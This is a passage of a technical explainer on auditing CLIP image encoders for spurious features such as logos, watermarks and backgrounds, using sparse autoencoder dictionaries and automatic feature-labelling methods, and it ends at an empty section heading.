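# Finding spurious features in CLIP encoders with sparse dictionaries and automatic concept labels

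## CLIP encoders and spurious features

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that a picture and a phrase describing it have similar embeddings. Developers have since used the image encoder for many other tasks, including image search, medical classification, and processing the visual input to systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

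A CLIP embedding can reflect a watermark, printed text, the background or the apparent sex of a person in the image, as well as the image's subject. Such a property is a spurious feature if it predicts the correct label in some data without being part of what the label means. If a spurious feature correlates with the correct label in the training images, a classifier built on the embeddings may come to rely on it, and will then fail on images where the correlation doesn't hold.

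Researchers can look for spurious features in a CLIP encoder before anyone has chosen a task for it. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the encoder's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Software then labels each entry with a word or short phrase, and a person can check the labels for anything suspicious. An entry for watermarks would show that the encoder represents watermarks, but it would take further evidence to show that a classifier's answers depend on them.

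### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Within a batch, the training program compares every image with every text, which makes over a billion comparisons. The measure is cosine similarity. For an image embedding x and a text embedding t,

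cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The training objective amounts to a very long multiple-choice question: given this image, which of the 32,768 texts came with it? It also poses the same question in reverse, from text to image. Each update to the networks raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones, and this contrast gives the method its name. No one supplies a list of classes. Whatever in an image helps to pick out its caption is worth encoding, and that includes words printed in the picture.

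CLIP's ability to match images with text also lets it classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a fire engine", embeds the phrases, and picks the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a fire engine has a similarity of 0.27 with the fire-engine phrase, 0.25 with the garbage-truck phrase and 0.22 with the minivan phrase. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, then exponentiates each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. At a scale of 100, the three classes get about 88%, 12% and under 1%. Because a lead of only 0.02 produces such a confident answer, a small disturbance can change the prediction. If a logo in the corner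 raised the garbage-truck similarity to 0.28, CLIP would predict garbage truck with a probability of 73%.

Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million images with class labels.

The other common way to use CLIP is a linear probe. The developer leaves the encoder frozen, embeds a set of images with known classes, and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings. Each class gets a vector of weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the image embedding, plus a constant. As Radford and colleagues point out, zero-shot classification is also linear, with the text embeddings serving as the weights. A probe instead learns its weights from example images. This usually makes it more accurate, by 10% to 25% on most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tested,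 but it can also learn any coincidental correlation in those examples. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on CLIP models of several sizes in *From What to How*. Text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but they did worse when a class name was ambiguous or when misleading text appeared in the image.

### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI built some CLIP image encoders as convolutional networks (versions of ResNet) and others as vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. The tokens pass through a series of layers, twelve in the smaller models.

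Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for every other token and outputs a mixture of their information using those weights. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

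Heads and MLPs add their output to a token without overwriting what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this out as a sum. For the class token after the last layer L,

h_L = h_0 + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting value. A normalization step and one last matrix turn h_L into the embedding. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how far one head or one layer moved an image toward the phrase "garbage truck". The normalization complicates the arithmetic only a little, since for any given image it comes close to a fixed rescaling. A harder problem is that a part can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

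### The Clever Hans effect

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany, but it was reacting to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* uses the story to introduce spurious correlations in machine learning, and researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

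Ordinary accuracy can almost completely hide a classifier's reliance on spurious features. In Waterbirds, a widely used test, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. According to the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), the training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them but wrong on every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the classifier does worst. In CelebA, another common test, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. *SegDebias* (2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP often relies on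 gendered facial features such as the eyes or nose for this task.

Most early work on the Clever Hans effect dealt with networks trained for one task on images with class labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in encoders trained without class labels. They examined four ResNet-50 encoders: CLIP, PubMedCLIP (a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images), and SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from images alone. They used BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two embeddings among pairs of image regions, one from each image. This shows which parts of the two images make their embeddings similar, and it requires no classification task.

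PubMedCLIP's similarity between chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text annotations on the scans. The researchers then trained a linear classifier for COVID-19 on its embeddings, using X-rays from two sources: an older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all COVID-negative, and a mixed collection hosted on GitHub. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images, where the classifier misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive. The 40% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 25 test images, but the contrast with the NIH images, on which the classifier made no mistakes, is still clear.

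A test on trucks gives firmer evidence because the team changed the cue directly. Photographs of garbage trucks in ImageNet often have a text logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that the similarity CLIP assigned to two such photographs depended on the logo. The team trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images.

| Encoder | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo inserted |
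|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

With the logo in place, 55% of the CLIP classifier's errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. When the team removed the ten groups of units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy was 85.0% with or without the logo. Removing twenty groups lowered both accuracies to 81.2%.

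The evidence on fish is less clear. Many ImageNet photographs of fish show a person holding the catch, and BiLRP traced the similarity between such images to the person for CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. Restricting the test set to images with people, and reweighting the classes so that a person in the frame no longer favored particular species, lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. But SimCLR did no better on the images without people (78.4%), so people alone cannot explain its drop. BarlowTwins scored 81.1% on those images, 5.5 points higher than on the images with people.

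Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the training methods more than to the data. Text and faces help match an image with its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies them. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same picture, which is easy when a person is in the middle of the frame.

### Why the usual remedies come too late

Group-DRO is one of the best-known ways to make a classifier less dependent on a spurious feature. It gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares it with several other methods and, like most of this literature, uses worst-group accuracy as the main measure. Worst-group accuracy can be computed only if someone has already named the suspected feature and labeled it in the test images. Group-DRO needs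 the same labels for the training images.

A newly trained encoder gives a developer nothing to annotate, because it has no classes and therefore no classification errors to inspect or groups to compare. Repairing a classifier built on the encoder means repeating the repair for every new task, as Kauffmann and colleagues note. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, warns that a flaw in the encoder can spread to all the specialized models built on it.

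Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Printed text, for example, is a distraction when identifying trucks but essential when reading street signs. A search that starts from the encoder can therefore produce only candidates, which someone who knows the task has to judge.

### Encoded and used

A property is encoded if it can be read from the representation, and used if changing it changes a prediction. The truck experiment shows that a property can be encoded without having a large effect on accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of the truck images in two dimensions, and the images with the inserted logo formed clusters separate from those without it, so the logo was clearly encoded. Yet inserting the logo into all 400 images lowered accuracy only from 85.0% to 80.5%, or from 340 correct answers to 322. More than 18 predictions may have changed, since some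 changes could cancel out or turn one wrong answer into another, but the classifier evidently still got the truck right on most images.

The geometry of a linear classifier explains how this can happen. Suppose that a feature adds an amount a of some direction v to the embedding, and that the classifier is choosing between classes A and B with weights w_A and w_B. Taking the feature away changes the gap between the two scores by

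a × v · (w_A − w_B).

If v is perpendicular to w_A − w_B, the choice between A and B does not depend on the feature, however prominent it is. Otherwise, the prediction changes only when the shift is larger than the winning class's existing lead. The same feature may therefore change the prediction in one task but not in another.

There is evidence that CLIP relies more heavily on backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's embeddings into 50 components and removed those that correspond to backgrounds. This raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), a study of 47 encoders, found that similarity between embeddings is sensitive to the quality setting of JPEG compression. The embeddings therefore encode this setting, but whether it alters predictions depends on the classifier.

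When researchers train a linear probe to predict a suspect property, they can easily mistake the property's presence in the network for evidence that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, since later computation may never use it. Interventions can also mislead. If a researcher removes a property and the predictions stay the same, the network may have held a second copy of the information elsewhere.

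### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some of an encoder's neurons can be labelled by noting what makes them fire, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. This makes it hard to list what the encoder represents by going through its neurons. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) matched CLIP's neurons with text descriptions and found neurons that combine, for example, ships and cars. The descriptions for one neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. If such a neuron also responded to watermarks, an auditor could not switch it off without disturbing how the encoder represents the other things.

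The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in very small networks. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them, as long as only a few features are present at a time.

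In a simple example with two neurons and three features, a ship produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a watermark (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron fires for both ships and watermarks, so its activation alone doesn't distinguish them. Using both neurons helps, but (0.7, 0.7) could still be either one watermark or a faint ship alongside a faint car. If most images contain few features, the explanation with fewer features is more likely. A sparse dictionary relies on this assumption and applies it to thousands of directions at once.

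Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis.

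## How a sparse dictionary is trained on an encoder

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run a large set of images through CLIP, save an internal vector for each image, and adjust the SAE until it can rebuild each vector from a small number of directions, called dictionary features. CLIP stays frozen, and the images need no class labels. In a typical case, Dreyer and colleagues trained an SAE with 30,000 features on ImageNet and represented each image with only 64 of them.

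### From vector to dictionary and back

An SAE has two layers. The first computes how active each dictionary feature is, and the second adds up the directions of the active ones. Papers usually call these layers the SAE's encoder and decoder, but they are separate from CLIP's image encoder. For a vector x from CLIP,

z = ReLU(W_in (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_out z + b

Here z contains one activation per dictionary feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_out are the directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The offset b is what all the vectors have in common, and c sets how much evidence each feature needs before it becomes active. The original vector is then

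x = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + error.

In the simplest version, training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the images:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

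The earlier example with two neurons and three properties shows why the penalty matters. A ship produced the vector (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a watermark (0.7, 0.7). Suppose the dictionary contains these three directions, b is zero and λ is 0.1. The SAE can rebuild the watermark's vector exactly in two ways. It can use a watermark activation of 1, with a penalty of 0.1, or ship and car activations of 0.7 each, with a total penalty of 0.14. Since both reconstructions are exact, the watermark activation gives a lower total loss only because of the penalty.

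The first layer has to arrive at this answer with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. These weights work for each property on its own:

- ship = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- car = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- watermark = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

For a ship with a watermark, however, the vector is (1.7, 0.7), and the watermark activation is 3.5 when it should be 1. No other weights would get all four images right. An SAE's activations are therefore estimates, and they are least reliable when directions overlap this much.

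### Ways of keeping the activations sparse

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations it keeps. In the example, the best activation a for a plain ship minimizes (1 − a)² + 0.1a, which gives 0.95 instead of 1. A property with a true strength of 0.05 or less gets an activation of zero. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) warn in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* that this shrinkage can hide subtle concepts. A faint watermark could be one of them.

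TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each image and set the rest to zero. Because they have no sparsity penalty, they avoid shrinkage, but they give a plain image as many features as a crowded one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so k is only the average number of features per image. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains a plain photograph, with strongest activations of 3.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and a crowded one, with 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. TopK keeps 3.0 and 0.3 for the first image and 2.5 and 2.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9, so if the 1.9 came from a watermark, BatchTopK would keep that feature and TopK would drop it.

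A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature during training. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it keep their full value. A penalty on the number of active features keeps the thresholds high enough that few features are active. BatchTopK SAEs also switch to a fixed threshold after training, so that an image's feature activations no longer depend on the other images in its batch.

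Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, learn to reconstruct each vector from several nested sets of features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the smallest set is the first few features in the dictionary, and each larger set extends further down the dictionary until it includes every feature. General properties tend to end up near the front. Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the number of active features instead. During training, their SAE reconstructs each vector from its 2, 4, 8 and so on strongest features, and the loss adds up all the errors.

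The smallest Matryoshka SAE that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP has 6,144 features, eight for each of the embedding's 768 numbers. On ImageNet it left 0.7% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a TopK SAE of the same size trained with k = 64. When they ran an ImageNet classifier on both the original and the rebuilt embeddings, its predictions agreed 98.7% of the time for the Matryoshka SAE and 93.0% for the TopK SAE. Someone reading the dictionary can't see what it leaves in the error term, so the TopK SAE's 7% disagreement rate matters for an audit. But about 17% of the Matryoshka SAE's activations were above zero, which is more than a thousand features per image. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the weak activations help with reconstruction and don't carry meaning, so an auditor needs some cutoff before reading the list of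 features.

### Where to attach the dictionary

The final embedding is the obvious place to start, because zero-shot classification and most linear probes use nothing else. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained its SAE there, where dictionary directions can also be compared with text embeddings to find labels. Dreyer and colleagues used the class token one step earlier, after the last layer but before the normalization and the final matrix. A dictionary at either point describes information that a classifier can use. It suits prominent text and properties of the whole picture, such as the setting or the style of photography. It does not show where in the image a property is, and because only a limited number of features can be active, the main subject may leave none for a small logo.

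*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses every token from layer 11 of the twelve-layer ViT-B/16, including the class token and all 196 patch tokens. Each of the 49,152 features in its autoencoder, PatchSAE, has an activation on every patch, which maps where the feature is active in the image. One feature, for example, responds to the printed word "MILK". These maps are well suited to finding watermarks, captions and corner logos. To score a whole image, though, Lim and colleagues count the patches on which a feature is active. A logo covering three patches would score far lower than a background covering a hundred, so an audit for small artifacts should also check the feature's highest activation on any single patch.

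Patch tokens can contain information that never reaches the classifier. CLIP computes its embedding from the class token alone, and the class token can get information from the patches only through attention. This can happen in one more layer after layer 11, but not after the last layer. A feature found in the final patch tokens therefore cannot affect zero-shot classification through them, although a system that takes patch tokens as input might use it. A dictionary trained on a middle layer may capture a cue before later layers blend it with other information, but those layers may also discard the cue.

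A dictionary can also cover individual attention heads. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that a single dictionary for a whole attention layer mixes the contributions of different heads. Their dictionary has a separate first layer for each head and a shared second layer that predicts the combined output of all the heads. Features for printed text were concentrated in particular heads. The images that activated such a feature often looked unrelated because they shared only similar lettering, such as strings like "Tamron" and "Tabor" in one group. An auditor who dismisses every feature whose images look unrelated could therefore discard the text features.

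The dictionaries in the table below differ widely in size. The last was trained by Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*.

| Dictionary | Attached to | Features | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | Class token, last layer | 30,000 | TopK, 64 per image |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Final embedding | 6,144 to 24,576 (ViT-L/14) | Nested TopK |
| Lim and colleagues | All tokens, layer 11 of 12 | 49,152 | L1 penalty |
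| Ro and colleagues | Patch tokens, last layer | 24,576 or 32,768 | BatchTopK, average of 30 per token |

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its training images, because a property absent from them gets no direction of its own. Zaigrajew et al. and Rao et al. used CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, while the others used ImageNet. A dictionary trained on ImageNet is unlikely to have a feature for the annotations on chest X-rays, for example, even if the encoder represents them.

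### Information scope

A map of a feature's activations can be a misleading guide to where the evidence for that feature lies. A feature labeled "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. Ro and colleagues use the term "information scope" for the area a feature depends on, and measure it by shifting the image slightly.

For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate it most. They enlarge each image by one row and one column of patches and cut out two crops, one starting a patch lower and further right than the other. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. They then compare the feature's two activation maps over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that activation would have to be moved to turn one map into the other. They divide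 this distance by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images to get the Contextual Dependency Score. A higher score means that the activation moves further from the same content between crops.

For ViT-B/16, the threshold was 0.14, or an average shift of about 2.6 patches. This classified 17,329 features as local and 7,247 as global. The global features were active mainly on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large values that earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. These tokens often sit in plain background areas, so a global feature may be active on an empty patch of sky unrelated to the property it represents.

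To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues removed it from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on the remainder.

| CLIP version | ImageNet accuracy, all features | Global features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

The smaller models depended on local features, but in the third model, removing either group raised accuracy. The score is therefore not a reliable guide to which features a classifier needs, and is more useful for deciding how to examine a suspicious one. If a local feature activates on a corner logo, covering the logo is a sensible test. A global feature might reflect lighting or the overall color of a scan, so covering the brightest patch would probably prove little. The score is also indirect, since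 Ro and colleagues infer the extent of the evidence from the stability of a map, and they chose the dividing line from the shape of a histogram.

### SpLiCE and fixed vocabularies

A dictionary can also be written in advance instead of trained. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) builds one from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and text from the web. It uses the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates and sexual or otherwise unsafe content. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a direction, so every feature has a label from the start.

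CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average vocabulary embedding from the text. For an image embedding z prepared in this way, and a matrix C whose columns are the vocabulary's directions, it then finds the weights w that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + …), with no weight below zero.

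This is a sparse regression, solved separately for each image. In the experiments it usually described an image with 5 to 20 terms.

SpLiCE can reveal spurious features that have ordinary names. "Lilac flowers" was a prominent term for ImageNet's monarch butterfly class, and Bhalla and colleagues checked the validation images by eye and found purple flowers in nearly half of those showing monarchs. Zero-shot classification worked nearly as well with SpLiCE's reconstructions as with the original embeddings, and better than with dictionaries of the same size that they had fitted directly to image embeddings.

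The reconstructions were poor, however. By cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic information, such as lighting or camera orientation, which their method isn't meant to capture. But an auditor may be looking for this information. For instance, the sensitivity of embeddings to JPEG quality is hard to express in a vocabulary of common caption words.

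The list can omit even ordinary objects. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names like "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly. The researchers could add these names because they knew which ones were missing, but nobody can add a name for an artifact that nobody has thought of, such as a ruler that one clinic places beside skin lesions. The regression then either leaves the artifact in the error or spreads it over words that point in a similar direction. Printed text causes another problem. SpLiCE described one street scene partly by the words on a sign, and you can't tell from a term alone whether the image contains the object or only its printed name.

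A learned dictionary can represent an unnamed artifact with its own direction. The label may still be wrong, because labeling usually relies on a word list, but a person can look at the images that activate the feature and see what they share. This only works if the SAE has learned a separate feature for the artifact, which is far from guaranteed.

### Dead and split features

Some dictionary features are dead, meaning they never become active. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that 335 of the 6,144 features in the TopK SAE with k = 64 were dead on the training images, compared with 4 in the Matryoshka version. Many SAEs include an extra loss term that trains dead features to help rebuild whatever the active ones missed, which brings some of them back into use. Dead features don't directly harm an audit, but they leave fewer features to represent the encoder's output. Rarely active features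 are a harder problem. Lim and colleagues found a large cluster of features with rare, weak activations, many of them impossible to interpret. Discarding the whole cluster would save time, but could remove a cue that appears in only a few images.

Splitting occurs when a dictionary spreads one concept over several features. It might have separate features for diagonal watermarks, corner logos and date stamps, and none for added text in general. Each feature then appears less important than the concept as a whole, and removing one leaves the others in place. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of language models, detects splitting by checking whether a classifier recognizes a concept much better when it can use two features instead of one. The study found more splitting in sparser SAEs.

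A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but its features are not necessarily easier to use. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched groups of features to attributes that people had marked in images. On CLIP and another encoder, DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

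### Absorption

Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. In one example from language models, a feature for American cities is active on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own features. The sparsity penalty causes these gaps by favoring a smaller total activation. Suppose that a watermark has direction g, that a particular photo agency's style adds a perpendicular direction s, and that both have length 1. Representing the agency's watermark with separate features for g and s takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the agency's feature points along g + s, a single activation of about 1.41 is enough, and the general watermark feature can stay inactive.

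An auditor who counts watermarked images with the general feature would then miss all of that agency's pictures. This error is serious if the agency supplied most of one class's photographs, because those images make watermarks a spurious feature. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so enlarging the dictionary wouldn't fix this.

### Merging

Merging is the most serious defect for an audit, because it can hide a spurious feature inside a legitimate one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied merging in artificial data and language models. When a dictionary has fewer features than the data has properties, an SAE that tracks one property tends to mix in part of a correlated one.

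Suppose that 20% of the garbage trucks in the training images have a logo, that truck and logo are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the dictionary has room for only one feature. A feature that points along the truck direction reconstructs plain trucks without error but misses the logo on the others, so the average squared error is 0.20. If the feature instead mixes one part logo with four parts truck, the error with the best activation for each image is 0.06 for plain trucks and 0.53 for trucks with logos, which averages 0.15. The SAE is trained to reduce this error, so the mixed feature is better for its objective. Chanin and colleagues found almost the same mixture in a trained SAE when the second property accompanied the first 20% of the time and never appeared alone. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing, because the reconstruction error causes it.

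The mixed feature's most active images would all show garbage trucks, and its label would probably be "garbage truck". Nothing in the list would indicate the logo. Tests on the feature would also be ambiguous, because if removing it changed a prediction, the classifier might have relied on the truck, the logo or both.

An SAE is especially likely to merge spurious features with the subject of the image because the two are correlated. The risk depends on their correlation in the images used to train the dictionary. It is greatest when the dictionary is trained on the same biased collection as the classifier, while a broad collection that also contains logos without trucks makes the SAE more likely to separate the two. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested several methods on known concepts and found that one type of SAE tolerated correlations of up to 0.5 between pairs of concepts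 before its features deteriorated. Another design remained stable even when two concepts always occurred together, so the risk also depends on the architecture.

Allowing too few active features has a similar effect, even in a dictionary of the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data from 50 known properties, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features learned mixtures of these properties, but its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 correct directions under the same limit. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. The low limit damaged every feature, while a limit of 18, which was too high, still left many features correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use for language models have too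 few active features. The right number for a CLIP image is unknown, and SAEs trained on CLIP range from a few dozen active features per image to more than a thousand.

Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. This reduces absorption, because the general features in the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the input without the more specific ones. But Chanin and colleagues found that the smallest dictionary is more prone to merging features because it is so narrow. Adjusting the loss weight of each level improved the balance between absorption and merging but eliminated neither.

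## How dictionary features get text labels, and tests of those labels

Nobody can look through tens of thousands of dictionary features by hand, so an auditor who suspects that the encoder relies on watermarks will usually start by searching the labels. If the software has labeled the watermark feature "kitchen", the search will miss it.

### Matching a direction to the nearest word

Discover-then-Name, the method of Rao and colleagues, labels features using only CLIP's text encoder. It embeds the 20,000 most common English words and labels each feature with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction.

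In zero-shot classification, text embeddings serve as the classifier's weights, so a feature's label is the word whose score the feature raises most. That word does not necessarily describe what the image contains. For example, if the dictionary had a feature for the logos on garbage trucks, its direction might lie closest to the text embedding of "truck". The label "truck" would correctly describe the feature's effect on zero-shot predictions, but it would not show that logos activate the feature.

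Rao and colleagues checked their labels in a user study. They sorted the features by how similar each one's direction was to its label, sampled from the top, middle and bottom of the list, and showed participants the images that activated each feature most. Participants judged whether the images had something in common and whether the label described it. The SAE's features did better than individual CLIP neurons on both questions. The images for low-similarity features often had no common theme, so an auditor can treat low similarity as a warning. Some features had a clear theme but a poor label.

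A smaller test used scene photographs that people had annotated with attributes. Rao and colleagues labeled the features with the attribute names and measured the overlap with the annotations. The features scored 18.3 out of 100, and a plain CLIP search for the attribute names scored 22.0.

### Matching activations to a word list

Many dictionaries sit at earlier points in the encoder, where directions can't be compared with text. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids the problem by using only activations, so it works for any unit in any vision network. A CLIP model first estimates p(t|x), the probability that word t describes image x, for every word in a list and every image in a collection. If B is the set of images that activate the feature, each word gets the score

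log p(t|B) − λ log p(t).

The first term rewards words that fit the images in B. The second penalizes words that fit almost any set of images, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Because it isn't obvious how many images belong in B, CLIP-Dissect gives each image a probability m of belonging, which falls from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. An image contributes log(1 − m + m p(t|x)) to the first term. If a word doesn't fit an image at all, its contribution is about −6.2 for the most active image and −3.5 for the hundredth. A word has to fit nearly all of the top images to avoid these penalties, which helps when an artifact appears in pictures of many different subjects. Images outside the top hundred don't affect the first term, even if they activate the feature moderately.

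### Averaging the top images

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead summarize the top images as a single vector. Their method, SemanticLens, crops each image to the region that appears to activate the feature, embeds the crops with a CLIP-like model, and averages the embeddings to get x̄. The score of a word with text embedding t is

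s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t_empty),

where t_empty is the embedding of an empty prompt. The highest-scoring word becomes the label, unless its score is below a threshold, in which case the feature gets no label. The empty prompt contributes the same amount to every word's score, so it can't change which word wins. It sets a minimum that the winner has to beat.

Averaging reduces the influence of whatever varies between the images. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough for a stable average. But averaging cannot remove something that most of the images share.

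Suppose that a feature responds to a stock-photo watermark, and that 20 of its 30 top images show kitchens. The word "kitchen" has a similarity of 0.27 with the kitchen pictures and 0.15 with the others, which averages to 0.23. "Watermark" has a similarity of 0.21 with all 30, and the empty prompt has 0.18. (Averaging the embeddings first rescales all these values equally.) Subtracting the empty prompt's similarity gives "kitchen" a score of 0.05 and "watermark" 0.03, so the feature is labeled "kitchen". With a different image collection, the same feature might have only 10 kitchens among its top images. "Kitchen" would then score 0.01, and the label would be "watermark".

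Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to label the 30,000-feature CLIP dictionary. Their word list was the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. For ViT-L/14, the 17,455 features that were active on at least 20 images received only 5,363 different labels. For most features, the images that activated them most strongly had little in common, but features with higher activations tended to have more similar top images, with a correlation of 0.75.

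### Free-text descriptions

A captioning model or multimodal language model can describe a feature's top images without a word list. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) do this in *Concepts from Representations* for an SAE trained on CLIP embeddings. For each feature, a multimodal model describes the details in each top image that would help identify the image's category. A language model then condenses the descriptions into candidate labels and scores them.

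The scoring prompt reserves high scores for candidates that are visible, help tell classes apart, and do not describe shortcuts such as the background. The pipeline then discards low-scoring candidates. This suits Gong and colleagues, who want to build an interpretable classifier, but an auditor would want to keep the shortcuts that the filter removes. The earlier prompt could also hide an artifact such as a watermark, because a model asked about categories is unlikely to mention it.

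### Labels for artifacts

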